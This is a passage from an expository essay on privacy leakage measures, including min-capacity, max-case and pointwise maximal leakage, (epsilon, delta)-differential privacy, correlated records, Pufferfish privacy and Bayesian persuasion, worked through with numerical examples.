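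*Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) considers an observer who can keep guessing until she is right, such as someone trying passwords on a stolen file. It measures leakage as the factor by which the output reduces her expected number of guesses, again maximised over all functions of the secret. For a yes-or-no question at even odds, she needs 1.5 guesses on average without any information. A coin-toss answer reduces this to 1.25, a factor of 1.2, but makes her first guess 1.5 times as likely to be right.

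### An honest analyst

The capacity theorem does not depend on the observer's motives, so it applies equally to a political scientist who wants to know in which of six cities a candidate got the most votes. In their work on differentially private programs, Alvim and colleagues define the usefulness of an output as the analyst's expected gain from it. If the gain is 1 for the right city and 0 for any other, usefulness equals the vulnerability of the answer.

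Alvim and colleagues treat all six answers as neighbours and assume that the program first works out the true answer and then randomises it without looking at the ballots again. The calculation is then the same as for one person's record with six possible values. At epsilon = ln 2, the column maxima add up to at most

6 × 2 / (5 + 2) = 12/7

If the analyst considers all six cities equally likely, her chance of naming the right one can rise from 1/6 to at most 12/7 × 1/6 = 2/7, or about 29%. The better of the two programs described earlier reaches this limit.

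An analyst who knows more beforehand may gain less from the same output. Suppose she thinks that two of the cities have a 10% chance each and the other four 20% each. Her best guess is right 20% of the time before she sees the output and 29% afterwards, so her chance rises by a factor of 1.43 instead of 1.71. A privacy officer would compare the 29% with the 20%, since the program is responsible only for the increase. The analyst cares about the 29% itself, because she wants to know how often she will be right.

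Changing the noise cannot relax the limit of 2/7 for analysts without also relaxing it for snoops. If the six cities are tied before the last ballot is counted, and its voter is equally likely to live in any of them, the winning city is the one where that voter lives. Any program that helped an analyst name the winner more accurately would therefore also help a snoop find out where the voter lives.

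In most elections, however, the winner doesn't depend on one ballot, and a program that looks at the votes again can use this. It could add two-sided geometric noise to the candidate's vote count in each city and name the city with the highest result. Changing one ballot alters at most two of the counts, by one vote each, so noise with an epsilon of (ln 2)/2 per count keeps the total at ln 2. If the leading city is 100 votes ahead, the program names the wrong one less than once in a trillion times. Changing the winner would take at least 50 altered ballots, and differential privacy lets that many changes alter the probability of a given output by a factor of up to 2^50. The analyst can therefore be almost certain of the winner, while the odds between any two values of a single ballot still change by at most a factor of 2.

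## A program that on rare runs publishes the secret

Differential privacy limits min-capacity, which in turn limits the average gain of every observer whose gains are never negative. But a program can have a tiny min-capacity without satisfying differential privacy for any finite epsilon.

Suppose a program holds one person's answer to a yes-or-no question. It publishes the answer on one run in a million, at random, and prints nothing on the others:

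| Secret | Output: "yes" | Output: "no" | Output: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.999999 |
| No | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |

The column maxima add up to 1.000001, so the min-capacity is about 0.0000014 bits. An observer who starts at even odds is right 50.00005% of the time. But the program publishes "yes" with probability 0.000001 when the true answer is "yes" and with probability 0 when it is "no". Multiplying 0 by a finite factor can't give 0.000001, so no finite epsilon satisfies the differential privacy guarantee.

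We can make the min-capacity as small as we like by making publication rarer, but the program still has no finite epsilon. A positive upper bound on min-capacity therefore implies no bound on epsilon. Epsilon is guaranteed to be finite only when the min-capacity is exactly zero, because all the rows are then identical and epsilon is zero too.

The same program leaks more bits if the secret has more possible values. With n equally likely values, there are n columns with a maximum of one in a million, plus the column for printing nothing. The observer's chance of a right guess goes up by a factor of

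1 + (n − 1)/1,000,000

For a million possible values, this is almost exactly 2, a leak of about one bit. Her chance of learning the secret rises from one in a million to two in a million, half from the rare runs that publish it and half from blind guessing on the rest. For a random 60-bit password, the leak is about 40 bits. The program publishes no more often, but a one-in-a-million chance of reading the password is about a trillion times her chance of guessing it blindly.

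### An unlikely secret

Alvim and colleagues give two reasons why a limit on min-entropy leakage doesn't limit epsilon. Leakage is an average, so a rare output adds little to it even if that output is very revealing. Leakage also depends on the prior, while epsilon does not.

They illustrate the second reason with a secret that the observer considers unlikely. Suppose a patient has one of ten diseases. Nine are common, with a prior probability of 11% each, and the tenth is rare, at 1%. If she has a common disease, a program publishes A or B with probability 0.5 each. If she has the rare one, it publishes A with probability 0.001 and B with probability 0.999.

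Whichever letter the observer sees, her best guess is one of the common diseases. She is right 11% of the time, the same as if she had seen no letter, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But the program is 500 times as likely to publish A for a common disease as for the rare one, so epsilon is ln 500, or about 6.2. As the probability of A for the rare disease approaches zero, epsilon grows without limit and the leakage stays at zero.

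Someone with other beliefs could learn a lot from this program. If she was 99% sure that the patient had the rare disease, seeing an A would reduce that to about 17%. Min-capacity, which is 0.58 bits here, takes such observers into account because it is a maximum over priors, but it doesn't deal with the averaging. Alvim and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that capacities can approach 0 while epsilon goes to infinity, as they do for the program that publishes its secret once in a million runs.

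### The most revealing output

Max-case leakage considers only the most revealing output instead of averaging over all outputs. *Explaining ε in local differential privacy* (Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi, 2022) defines it, for any gain function, as the observer's best expected gain after that output divided by her best expected gain beforehand. As with the other measures, the base-2 logarithm gives the leakage in bits. If an observer of the one-in-a-million program starts at even odds, a published "yes" raises her chance of guessing right from 1/2 to 1, so the max-case leakage is one bit, however rarely the program publishes the secret.

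Differential privacy limits this ratio for every output. The quicker argument for one person's record showed that no output can multiply the probability of any value by more than e^ε. If π(x) is the prior probability of the value x and π(x | y) its probability after output y, then π(x | y) ≤ e^ε · π(x). Now take any action w whose gains g(w, x) are never negative. Its expected gain after output y is

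sum over x of π(x | y) · g(w, x) ≤ e^ε · ( sum over x of π(x) · g(w, x) )

The sum on the right is the expected gain from the same action before the output, which can't exceed the best expected gain available then. This is true of every action, including the one the observer prefers after seeing y. So as long as her gains are never negative, no output can multiply her best expected gain by more than e^ε, whatever her prior and goals.

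No smaller factor would do. Let epsilon be the smallest value that the program satisfies. There is then an output y that is exactly e^ε times as likely for some value a as for some other value b. Suppose a blackmailer thinks the value is a with probability t and b with probability 1 − t, and a threat earns him 1 if it is a and nothing if it is b. His expected gain is t at first. After he sees y, it is his new probability for a, so it has gone up by a factor of

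e^ε / ( 1 + t · (e^ε − 1) )

This gets as close to e^ε as we like when t is small.

So e^ε is exactly the limit on the factor by which a single output can raise an observer's expected gain, over all priors and all non-negative gain functions. For the one-in-a-million program, a published "yes" multiplies the blackmailer's expected gain by 1/t, which can be arbitrarily large, consistent with the program having no finite epsilon. Fernandes and colleagues say that others had already interpreted epsilon as a capacity, but with a measure that no gain function can express, so that measure didn't correspond to anything an attacker might want.

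### Choosing between two programs

A smaller epsilon lowers the limit for the worst observer, but it doesn't mean that every observer learns less. Fernandes and colleagues show this with a survey question that has three possible answers, "yes", "maybe" and "no". A respondent can choose between two methods. One adds two-sided geometric noise to her position on the scale and moves any result beyond the end back to the end. With this method, a published "yes" is twice as likely if the truth is "yes" as if it is "maybe", and four times as likely as if it is "no", so epsilon is ln 4. The other method is generalised randomised response with epsilon = ln 3, which reports the true answer three times in five. The first two rows below are for an observer who considers the three answers equally likely:

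| Factor by which the observer gains | Geometric noise | Randomised response |
|---|---|---|
| One guess, average over outputs | 1.67 | 1.80 |
| One guess, most revealing output | 1.71 | 1.80 |
| Any prior and any non-negative gains, most revealing output | up to 4 | up to 3 |

Someone who only wants to guess the answer does better against randomised response, even though its epsilon is smaller. The factor of 4 arises only for an unusual observer, who is almost certain that the truth is "no" and gains only if it is "yes".

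Fernandes and colleagues conclude that randomised response is generally safer if every output matters, because no observer can gain more than threefold. If only averages matter, geometric noise is generally safer, because 1.67 and 1.80 are also the highest average factors for any prior and any non-negative gain function.

In 2019, Chatzikokolakis, Fernandes and Palamidessi studied refinement orders, which compare programs across all observers, for max-case leakage. Gonze and colleagues report that if one program is at least as safe as another on average against every observer, it is also at least as safe at its most revealing output. They add that for generalised randomised response and several other methods, lowering epsilon without changing the method makes the program safer against every observer. A lower epsilon doesn't guarantee this when we compare different methods, as the respondent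 did.

The one-in-a-million program has the same max-case leakage, for every observer, as a program that publishes the answer every time. Both can leave the observer certain of "yes" or certain of "no", and no output can reveal more than that. Yet hardly anyone would be indifferent between the two programs. The one-in-a-million program looked almost perfectly safe when we averaged over outputs, but by the max-case measure it looks as bad as having no protection at all.

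### Leakage as something that varies between runs

If we know roughly what the observer believes, we can keep a separate figure for each output instead of reducing the figures to an average or a maximum. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) fixes the prior and measures how much each output could multiply an observer's expected gain, for any non-negative gain function. The most it could do so is the largest factor by which the output raises the probability of any value of the secret, and the logarithm of that factor is the pointwise maximal leakage. The paper also proves that the result is the same if the observer instead wants to guess some function of the secret, possibly a randomized one.

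If a password checker's secret is one of a million equally likely passwords, one test leaks one bit, a factor of 2. That factor is an average over two cases. It is about 1.000001 if the tested password is wrong and a million if it is right.

According to Saeidian and colleagues, earlier researchers had considered measuring the leakage from each output separately, but gave up for two reasons. The first was that an output can make a secret harder to guess, so its leakage would be negative. Fernandes and colleagues give an example of this, although they use it for another purpose. A person reports her eye colour as blue or green. She says "blue" with probability 75% if her eyes are blue, 25% if they are green and 95% if they are blue-green. An observer initially gives green a probability of 50% and the other two colours 25% each. After hearing "blue", the observer's best guess changes from green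 to blue-green, but its chance of being right falls from 50% to 43%.

Pointwise maximal leakage can't be negative, because probabilities add up to 1, so they can't all fall. Here the probability of blue-green has risen from 25% to 43%, a factor of 1.73. An observer who would profit only if the eyes are blue-green has gained, even though someone who wants to name the right colour has lost.

The other reason was that a program may give the secret away by suppressing its revealing outputs. Suppose a program sometimes publishes "yes" when the true answer is yes, and otherwise prints nothing. If a censor replaces each "yes" with "withheld", a reader who sees "withheld" still knows the answer. Saeidian and colleagues accept this point but don't think it is a reason to stop measuring individual outputs.

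Fixing the observer's prior can give a much lower limit than epsilon does. In the eye-colour example, a "green" report is 15 times as likely from someone with green eyes as from someone with blue-green eyes, so epsilon is ln 15 and the general limit is a factor of 15. For an observer with the stated beliefs, neither report can multiply her gain by more than 1.73. This lower limit is only as reliable as the assumption about her beliefs. A lopsided prior can raise it. For a coin-toss answer, the limit is 1.5 if the observer starts at even odds, but 2.5 if she initially gives one value a 10% chance. Min-entropy leakage, by contrast, is greatest when all values are equally likely.

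Later papers build on this measure. *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) considers how to design programs when every output's leakage must stay below a cap. *Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (2024) explains that the gain-function definition also extends to secrets with infinitely many possible values, which would include an exact location or a blood-pressure reading.

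### An allowance for rare failures

When leakage varies from run to run, a publisher could make several promises about it. Saeidian and colleagues define one that limits the leakage of every output, one that limits the average leakage, and one that limits the leakage except with some small probability. The one-in-a-million program would do well under the last promise, because it leaks nothing except with probability 0.000001.

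Post-processing can break such a promise. Saeidian and colleagues give an example with four equally likely secrets. With probability 1/6, the program's output reveals the secret completely, which is a factor of 4. Otherwise the factor is 1.2. If someone merges each revealing output with an ordinary one, so that a reader can't tell which occurred, every output has a factor of 1.33. The reader now has less information, but the factor exceeds 1.2 on every run, which breaks the promise of "at most 1.2, except with probability 1/6".

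Differential privacy avoids this problem by adding the allowance, called delta, to the limit itself. A program satisfies (epsilon, delta)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring inputs x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

P(output in S, given x) ≤ e^ε · P(output in S, given x′) + δ

The proof that post-processing is harmless still works, because it only replaces a set of final results with the set of outputs that lead to them. The one-in-a-million program satisfies the definition with epsilon = 0 and delta = 0.000001, because changing the answer changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most delta.

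For a yes-or-no secret, we can work out what delta adds to an observer's chance of guessing correctly. Suppose she starts at even odds, and let S be the set of outputs after which she guesses "yes". Let p be the probability that she is right if the truth is "yes", and q the probability that she is right if it is "no". The definition, applied once to S and once to all the other outputs, gives

p ≤ e^ε · (1 − q) + δ

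q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p) + δ

Adding these and collecting the terms in p + q gives

p + q ≤ (2e^ε + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

Her average chance of being right rises from 1/2 to (p + q)/2, which is an increase by a factor of p + q. If she guesses as well as possible, p + q is also the sum of the column maxima, so the same ceiling limits the factor by which any observer's average gain can rise, whatever her prior, as long as her gains are non-negative. With delta = 0, the ceiling is the one-person bound for two values. For the one-in-a-million program, the ceiling is 1.000001, which is exact. At epsilon = ln 3, a delta of one in a million raises the ceiling only from 1.5 to 1.5000005.

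Delta can make much more difference when a secret is hard to guess. If we write down the inequality for every pair of n possible values and add them all up, the ceiling becomes

n · (e^ε + (n − 1) · δ)/(e^ε + n − 1)

At epsilon = 0, this is 1 + (n − 1) · δ, the factor we found for the one-in-a-million program with n possible secrets.

Google's VaultGemma has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each training sequence. Suppose one sequence contains a random 60-bit password that appears nowhere else. Epsilon alone would limit an observer's chance of guessing the password from the model to about 1 in 160 quadrillion, but delta, the allowance for failures, raises that limit to about 1 in 9 billion. The chance is still tiny, but almost all of it comes from delta.

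The number of people in a database also affects how small delta should be. The program in the previous section that publishes the password of one user out of 1,000, picked at random, satisfies the definition with epsilon = 0 and delta = 0.001, because changing one user's password affects the output only if the program picks that user. So a delta of 0.001 allows a program that exposes somebody every time it runs. To rule this out, delta must be smaller than one divided by the number of people, and preferably much smaller.

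### When to average

Suppose a company asks a million customers a question and runs the one-in-a-million program on each answer. It should expect to expose one customer. If it pays 10,000 in compensation for each exposure, the expected cost is 0.01 per customer, which it can treat like any other expense. An average measure suits the company because it bears all the losses and they add up.

The customer whose answer gets out bears the whole loss, however small the average loss over a million people. If she had randomised her own answer at epsilon = 0.1, nobody who started at even odds could have become more than 52.5% sure of her true answer, whatever the output.

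Still, she might sensibly prefer the one-in-a-million program, depending on how sure an observer has to be before he can harm her. Randomised answers reveal a little about everyone. Suppose an insurer thinks that each customer has a 50% chance of being ill and turns away anyone for whom that chance exceeds 52%. With randomised answers, half of the customers would lose their insurance, because each reported "yes" raises the probability to 52.5%. Under the one-in-a-million program, a customer would lose hers with a probability of one in two million. If the insurer's threshold were 60%, the randomised answers would harm nobody, and the one-in-a-million program would be riskier.

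Low average leakage for a single run is reassuring only if something also limits the number of runs. An observer who runs the one-in-a-million program a million times on the same answer has a 63% chance of seeing that answer published. Finite epsilons also add up over repeated runs, but their sum still limits what the observer can learn from any particular set of outputs.

Saeidian and colleagues think an average may not be strict enough for sensitive fields such as healthcare. They want designers to look at how leakage varies across outputs and decide for each application whether a rare but serious disclosure is acceptable.

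They also describe a practical difficulty with strict worst-case limits. When people randomise their own answers, a small epsilon makes the statistics much less accurate, so organisations sometimes choose a very large one. They cite Tang and co-authors, who found that Apple's system used a small epsilon for each piece of data, but that one person's total could reach 16 a day. At that level, the odds between two possible values of her data could change by a factor of almost nine million in a day.

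## Records that reveal one another

A limit on what an output reveals about one record gives less protection when other people's records contain the same information. Suppose ten relatives either all have a certain genetic trait or all lack it. Each answers a survey question about the trait, using coin tosses to randomise her answer so that it is true with probability 3/4, which makes epsilon ln 3. An observer who starts at even odds and hears only one relative's answer can guess whether that relative has the trait with 75% accuracy. The accuracy rises to about 95% if the observer hears all ten answers and knows that the relatives either all have the trait or all lack it.

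Her best strategy is to believe the majority, or to toss a coin if the answers split evenly. Each answer by which one side leads multiplies the odds by 3:

| True answers out of ten | Probability | Odds in favour of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6% | 59,049 to 1 |
| 9 | 18.8% | 6,561 to 1 |
| 8 | 28.2% | 729 to 1 |
| 7 | 25.0% | 81 to 1 |
| 6 | 14.6% | 9 to 1 |
| 5 | 5.8% | even |
| 4 or fewer | 2.0% | against the truth |

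The first five rows add up to 92.2%. She also guesses correctly in half of the even splits, which brings the total to 95.1%. Her chance of guessing correctly has risen by a factor of 1.9, a leak of 0.93 bits. This exceeds the one-person bound for epsilon = ln 3, which is a factor of 1.5, or 0.585 bits.

She learns as much from ten relatives who each answer once as she would from one person who answered ten times. Ten answers from one person would have a total epsilon of 10 ln 3. With the relatives, each record affects only one answer, so all ten answers together still satisfy the definition at epsilon = ln 3.

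### What the one-person bound assumes

The proof of the one-person bound held everyone else's record fixed, so it describes an observer who already knows those records. If she knows nine of the relatives' records, she also knows the tenth. She is certain of it both before and after the survey, so nothing leaks and the bound holds. Researchers often call this observer a "strong adversary". *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) points out that the name is misleading, because an observer who knows less can sometimes learn more from the output.

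The bound also holds for an observer who considers the records independent. Let a be the value of one relative's record, say Ada's, and let r stand for a possible combination of everyone else's records. Then

P(output, given that Ada's record is a) = sum over r of P(r, given that Ada's record is a) · P(output, given a and r)

Under differential privacy, changing a from "yes" to "no" multiplies or divides the last factor by at most e^ε, whatever r is. If the records are independent, the weights stay the same, so the sum also changes by at most a factor of e^ε. But if Ada's record is evidence about the others, the weights change too, and differential privacy doesn't limit that change. For the ten relatives, all the weight moves from "the other nine have the trait" to "the other nine lack it". Ten "yes" answers have a probability of (3/4)^10 in the first case and (1/4)^10 in the second, a ratio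 of 59,049.

One person's record can reveal something about another's even when the two are imperfectly correlated. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of Ada and her son Byron, who are considering a survey about a genetic disease. Suppose Ada has an even chance of having it, and Byron's status matches hers 90% of the time. His randomised answer then matches her status 70% of the time, so a "yes" from him multiplies the odds that she has the disease by 7/3. If both say "yes", the odds reach 7 to 1, or 87.5%, whereas her "yes" alone would raise them only to 3 to 1. On average, an observer still guesses Ada's status correctly 75% of the time, because Ada's answer remains the better guide when the two disagree.

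### The objection of Kifer and Machanavajjhala

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala raised this problem in 2011. As Alvim and colleagues summarise the argument, correlations between records can violate the guarantees people generally expect from differential privacy, so those guarantees depend on an assumption about the prior. Kifer and Machanavajjhala also proved a more general result, which they called a no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem states that it is impossible to guarantee privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what the adversary already knows (Machanavajjhala, 2012, *Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy*).

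The difficulty arises because a useful program must produce different outputs, or the same outputs with different probabilities, for at least some pairs of databases. If an observer has ruled out every database except one such pair, whatever helps her decide between the two also gives her information about each person whose record differs between them. The clinic whose 21 patients were either all infected or all healthy is an example.

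### A study that informs on people outside it

Dwork had already argued that no useful data release can prevent all learning about a person. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, by Shiva Kasiviswanathan and Adam Smith, illustrates her point with a clinical study of smoking and lung disease. A health insurer that didn't know of the link reads the study and raises premiums for all smokers. Alice, who smokes, then pays more even if she didn't take part in the study.

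Suppose the insurer thinks it equally likely that 5% or 25% of smokers develop the disease, so she gives Alice a 15% chance. A large study with epsilon = 0.1 then convinces her that the true figure is 25%. Her estimate for Alice has risen by a factor of 1.67, though e^0.1 is about 1.11 and the study contains no data about Alice.

This is the same effect as with the ten relatives. To the insurer, smokers' records reveal information about one another because they all depend on the same unknown rate. If she had already known the rate and considered the records otherwise independent, she would have learned nothing about Alice from other smokers' records.

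Adding noise until this effect disappeared would defeat the purpose of the study, which was to find out how dangerous smoking is. The finding may even help Alice if it persuades her to stop smoking. According to Kasiviswanathan and Smith, impossibility results by Dwork and Moni Naor, and by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, imply that no program that provides nontrivial information can keep every observer's beliefs close to what they were before seeing the output.

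### What one person's record changes

Differential privacy can guarantee Alice that her own record makes little difference. Kasiviswanathan and Smith compare an observer's beliefs after seeing the same output in two cases. In one the program used Alice's record, and in the other it used a fixed default value. For each possible database, this replacement changes the probability of the output by a factor of at most e^ε. Bayes' rule also rescales the results to add up to 1, which can contribute another factor of up to e^ε. The observer's probability for any statement about the data therefore differs between the two cases by a factor of at most e^(2ε), whatever the observer's prior.

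At epsilon = 0.1, this factor is about 1.22. If the insurer puts Alice's chance of disease at 25% after reading the published result of a study that includes her record, it would have put that chance between 20.5% and 30.5% had the study published the same result without her record.

Tschantz and colleagues make the same defence in terms of cause and effect. They distinguish between seeing that Ada's record has a certain value and setting it to that value, as an experimenter would. Seeing her record can tell us about Byron's. Setting it tells us nothing about his, because the record is only an entry in a database and altering it doesn't alter anyone's genes. The probability of an output after such an intervention is

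P(output, if we set Ada's record to a) = sum over r of P(r) · P(output, given a and r)

The weights no longer depend on a, so changing a changes the sum by a factor of at most e^ε, however closely the records are related. Setting Ada's record to "yes" rather than "no" makes it three times as likely that all ten relatives answer "yes", because it changes only the probability of her own answer. The ratio of 59,049 came from seeing her record, which also revealed the other nine.

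Medical researchers call this kind of ratio a relative risk, which measures how much more likely an outcome is with a treatment than without it. Tschantz and colleagues prove that differential privacy is equivalent to limiting the relative risk of every output to e^ε when we change one record, in every possible population. A limit for a single population would be weaker. For example, suppose two records can each be 0, 1 or 2, but nobody in the actual population has a 2. A program publishes 0 if both records are 2, and otherwise tosses a fair coin to choose between publishing 0 and 1. Setting one record to 2 has no effect in this population, since the other record is never 2, but the program has no finite ε.

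At epsilon = 0, changing a record has no effect on the output. Tschantz and co-authors had earlier shown that noninterference for randomized programs amounts to the absence of any causal effect, so the causal reading fits both noninterference and its relaxed form, differential privacy.

The causal reading also explains why researchers disagree about whether differential privacy assumes independent records. Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2024), in *Rényi Pufferfish Privacy*, write that the guarantees of differential privacy rest on this assumption. Tschantz and colleagues, replying to earlier claims of this kind, argue that differential privacy limits the effect of a person's record without assuming either that records are independent or that the observer knows all the other records. They say one of these assumptions is needed only to limit what somebody can infer about the person.

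Changing Ada's record is different from changing her genes. If a scientist could change her genes before Byron's birth, the change would also affect his genes and his record, so its effect on the output could correspond to twice epsilon. Tschantz and colleagues connect this with a distinction drawn by Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, between secrets about you and secrets from you. Byron's answer can reveal things about Ada no matter what she chooses to tell the survey.

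The causal guarantee is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to take part in a survey. If one of the ten relatives withdraws, the observer is still right exactly 95.1% of the time. Nine answers always have a majority, and a tenth can at most turn it into a tie, where neither guess is better. So each relative's own answer doesn't help the observer on average. But the guarantee for one person's decision doesn't cover a decision the family makes together, and if all ten withdraw, the observer's chance of being right falls to 50%.

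### Limits on the increase and limits on success

A publisher can limit the factor by which the output raises an observer's chance of guessing the secret correctly, but can't cap the chance itself for every observer, because some may already know the secret. The relatives' family doctor, for example, is 99% sure that they have the trait before reading the survey.

After seeing the ten answers, the doctor is right 99.5% of the time, 1.005 times as often as before. The table for this problem has two rows, one for a family with the trait and one for a family without it, and its column maxima add up to 1.9. The answers can therefore multiply an observer's chance of correctly guessing whether the family has the trait by at most 1.9, whatever the observer believed beforehand.

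This limit depends on knowing that the ten people share the trait. If the publisher doesn't know how the records are related, the whole-database bound still applies. For ten yes-or-no records at epsilon = ln 3, that bound is a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. It holds for every prior and, by the capacity theorem, for guesses about one relative as well as about the whole list. But an observer who starts at even odds can at most double her chance of guessing right, so a limit of 58 gives a relative no reassurance. To promise something useful about what others can infer, the publisher has to assume something about which records are related.

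One option is to protect the whole family as if it were a single record. To limit the ratio to 3 when all ten records change together, each relative must use an epsilon of (ln 3)/10, or about 0.11. Each answer is then true only 52.7% of the time, and an observer who pools all ten is right 57% of the time. In a survey of 1,000 people, the smaller epsilon would raise the standard error of the estimated share from about 3 percentage points to about 29.

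### Pufferfish privacy

Kifer and Machanavajjhala later proposed Pufferfish privacy, in which the publisher states the assumptions openly. She lists the secrets to protect, the pairs of secrets that observers must find hard to tell apart, and the priors that observers might hold. For every listed pair s and s′, every listed prior that gives both a positive probability, and every set S of outputs, the program must satisfy

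P(output in S, given s) ≤ e^ε · P(output in S, given s′)

This looks like differential privacy, but s may be a single fact about one person. The probabilities then account for everything that fact implies about the other records under the prior. *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022) shows that differential privacy is the special case in which one record is private, the rest of the database is public, and the list includes every prior.

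Suppose the two secrets that should be hard to tell apart are "Ada has the trait" and "Ada lacks it". If the publisher lists only priors that treat the ten records as independent, the survey satisfies Pufferfish privacy at epsilon = ln 3. If she adds a prior under which either all ten people have the trait or none do, the same survey needs an epsilon of 10 ln 3, or about 11. This is a much weaker guarantee, but it accounts for what the ten answers together can reveal about Ada.

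A longer list of priors usually requires more noise. Pierquin and colleagues note that if the list is too broad, the no-free-lunch theorem applies and the results become useless. A carefully chosen list can require less noise than protecting a group as one record. In one of their examples, a program publishes the sum of two people's values, which may be correlated. Suppose the values are incomes, and everyone knows that one is at most 50,000 and the other at most 200,000. If the publisher protects the pair as a group and allows each income to vary up to 200,000, the noise has to hide a change of 400,000. With the separate limits, the largest change it has to hide is 250,000.

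The most general method of setting the noise, the Wasserstein mechanism, compares the probabilities of the true answer under each of the two secrets. It finds the way to turn one set of probabilities into the other that keeps the longest move as short as possible, and scales the noise to the length of that move. Suppose a program counts how many of Ada and Byron are ill. If their diagnoses are independent, the longest move is 1. If they always have the same diagnosis, it is 2, because the count goes from 0 to 2. Even with a slight positive correlation, some of the probability must move from 0 to 2, so the method adds as much noise as it would if the diagnoses always matched. Pierquin and colleagues reduce this excess noise by ignoring long moves that are very unlikely, or by using a distance that averages over the moves.

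Pufferfish privacy also lacks a general composition rule. Suppose the publisher protects only Ada's record and lists a single prior, under which Byron's record is as random as a fair coin toss and independent of hers. His record can then serve as the random bit in the earlier example of two programs that leak nothing separately but reveal a secret together. Publishing his record satisfies the requirement at epsilon = 0, and so does publishing whether the two records differ, but the two results together reveal Ada's record. Neither program would satisfy differential privacy at any finite epsilon, because neither adds noise of its own.

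This makes it difficult to use Pufferfish privacy for machine learning, where a program uses the same data thousands of times. Nuradha and Goldfeld offer a version based on Shannon's measure of information that composes more flexibly, especially when later queries don't depend on earlier answers. Its guarantee is weaker because it limits leakage only on average over outputs. Pierquin and colleagues avoid composition for some training methods in which each step adds noise and brings any two possible versions of the model closer together. The influence of data used early then fades, so they can bound what the final model reveals without adding up the privacy losses from every step.

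The publisher may also have left out the prior that an observer holds. Pierquin and colleagues cite a theorem by Song and co-authors that covers this case. If the observer's prior is within a distance Δ of a listed one, the guarantee still holds with epsilon increased by 2Δ. The distance depends on the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two priors assign to the same data, so it can be very large even when the priors agree about almost everything. Pierquin and colleagues prove a version that uses a less extreme measure of distance. Neither theorem helps much if the publisher assumed that the ten relatives were strangers, because an observer who knows that they share a trait has a prior far from any on the list.

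## A prosecutor who chooses what evidence the judge sees

The observers in the previous sections wanted to learn a secret, and a limit on leakage restricted how much an output could help them. Someone who controls an output may instead want to change what its reader does. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses how far one person can steer another just by choosing what information she gets. Its main example shows that less information doesn't always mean less influence, so a limit on leakage doesn't necessarily limit steering.

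A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while the judge wants just verdicts. The judge initially thinks each defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and she convicts if the evidence raises that chance to at least 50%. The prosecutor decides in advance how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result.

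Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants, all of them guilty. But the prosecutor can double the number of convictions with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones:

| Secret: the truth | Output: "guilty" | Output: "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
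| Guilty | 1 | 0 |
| Innocent | 3/7 | 4/7 |

The report is "guilty" for 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants, and half of these are guilty. When the judge sees a "guilty" report, she therefore puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50%. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts in a tie, but the prosecutor could avoid the tie by reporting "guilty" for slightly fewer innocent people. The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

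No investigation can get the judge to convict more than 60% of defendants. Under Bayes' rule, her posterior probabilities of guilt, averaged over the reports, must equal her prior of 30%. If she convicts a share c of defendants, each with a probability of guilt of at least 50%, those cases contribute at least c/2 to the average, so c/2 can be at most 30%. To reach the 60% limit, the prosecutor has to make her certain of innocence whenever she acquits.

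### The leakage of the prosecutor's rule

Before any report, the judge's best guess is that a defendant is innocent, and she is right 70% of the time. Under the prosecutor's rule, she judges correctly all of the 40% of defendants whose report is "innocent" and half of the other 60%. She is still right 70% of the time, so the min-entropy leakage at her prior is zero. Full disclosure would make her right every time, for a leakage of log₂(1/0.7), or 0.515 bits.

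The column maxima of the prosecutor's rule are 1 and 4/7, which gives a min-capacity of 0.652 bits. The table adds the Shannon leak for comparison:

| Investigation | Defendants she convicts | Min-entropy leakage at her prior | Min-capacity | Shannon leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 30% | 0.515 bits | 1 bit | 0.881 bits |
| Prosecutor's rule | 60% | 0 bits | 0.652 bits | 0.281 bits |

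By all three measures, the prosecutor's rule reveals less than full disclosure, though it steers the judge more. A zero-bit cap on leakage at her prior would forbid full disclosure but allow the prosecutor's rule, as would a 0.7-bit cap on min-capacity. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) deduct from the sender's payoff an amount proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty. If entropy measures that uncertainty, the deduction is three times as large for full disclosure as for the prosecutor's rule.

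The judge cares only about being right, so the zero leakage means the report is worthless to her. It changes her decision about 60% of defendants without making her right more often, because the prosecutor chooses the evidence so that whenever she convicts, acquittal is just as likely to be right.

A tighter cap on min-capacity would restrain him. Let g be the probability that the judge convicts a guilty defendant, and h the probability that she convicts an innocent one. She convicts only if the defendants concerned are at least as likely to be guilty as innocent, so 0.7h ≤ 0.3g, which means that h is at most 3g/7. The sum of the column maxima, F, is at least 1 + g − h, and therefore at least 1 + 4g/7. The share of defendants she convicts is

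0.3g + 0.7h ≤ 0.6g ≤ 1.05 · (F − 1)

With a min-capacity of 0.1 bits, F is 1.07, so the prosecutor can get at most 7.5% of defendants convicted. But this limit depends heavily on the judge's prior. If her prior were 49% instead of 30%, an investigation with a min-capacity of less than 0.06 bits could raise her conviction rate from zero to 98%.

### A limit on every report

Suppose the court instead requires the report to satisfy epsilon-differential privacy, with "guilty" and "innocent" as neighbouring inputs. The prosecutor's rule and full disclosure both violate this requirement for every finite epsilon, since neither ever reports "innocent" for a guilty defendant.

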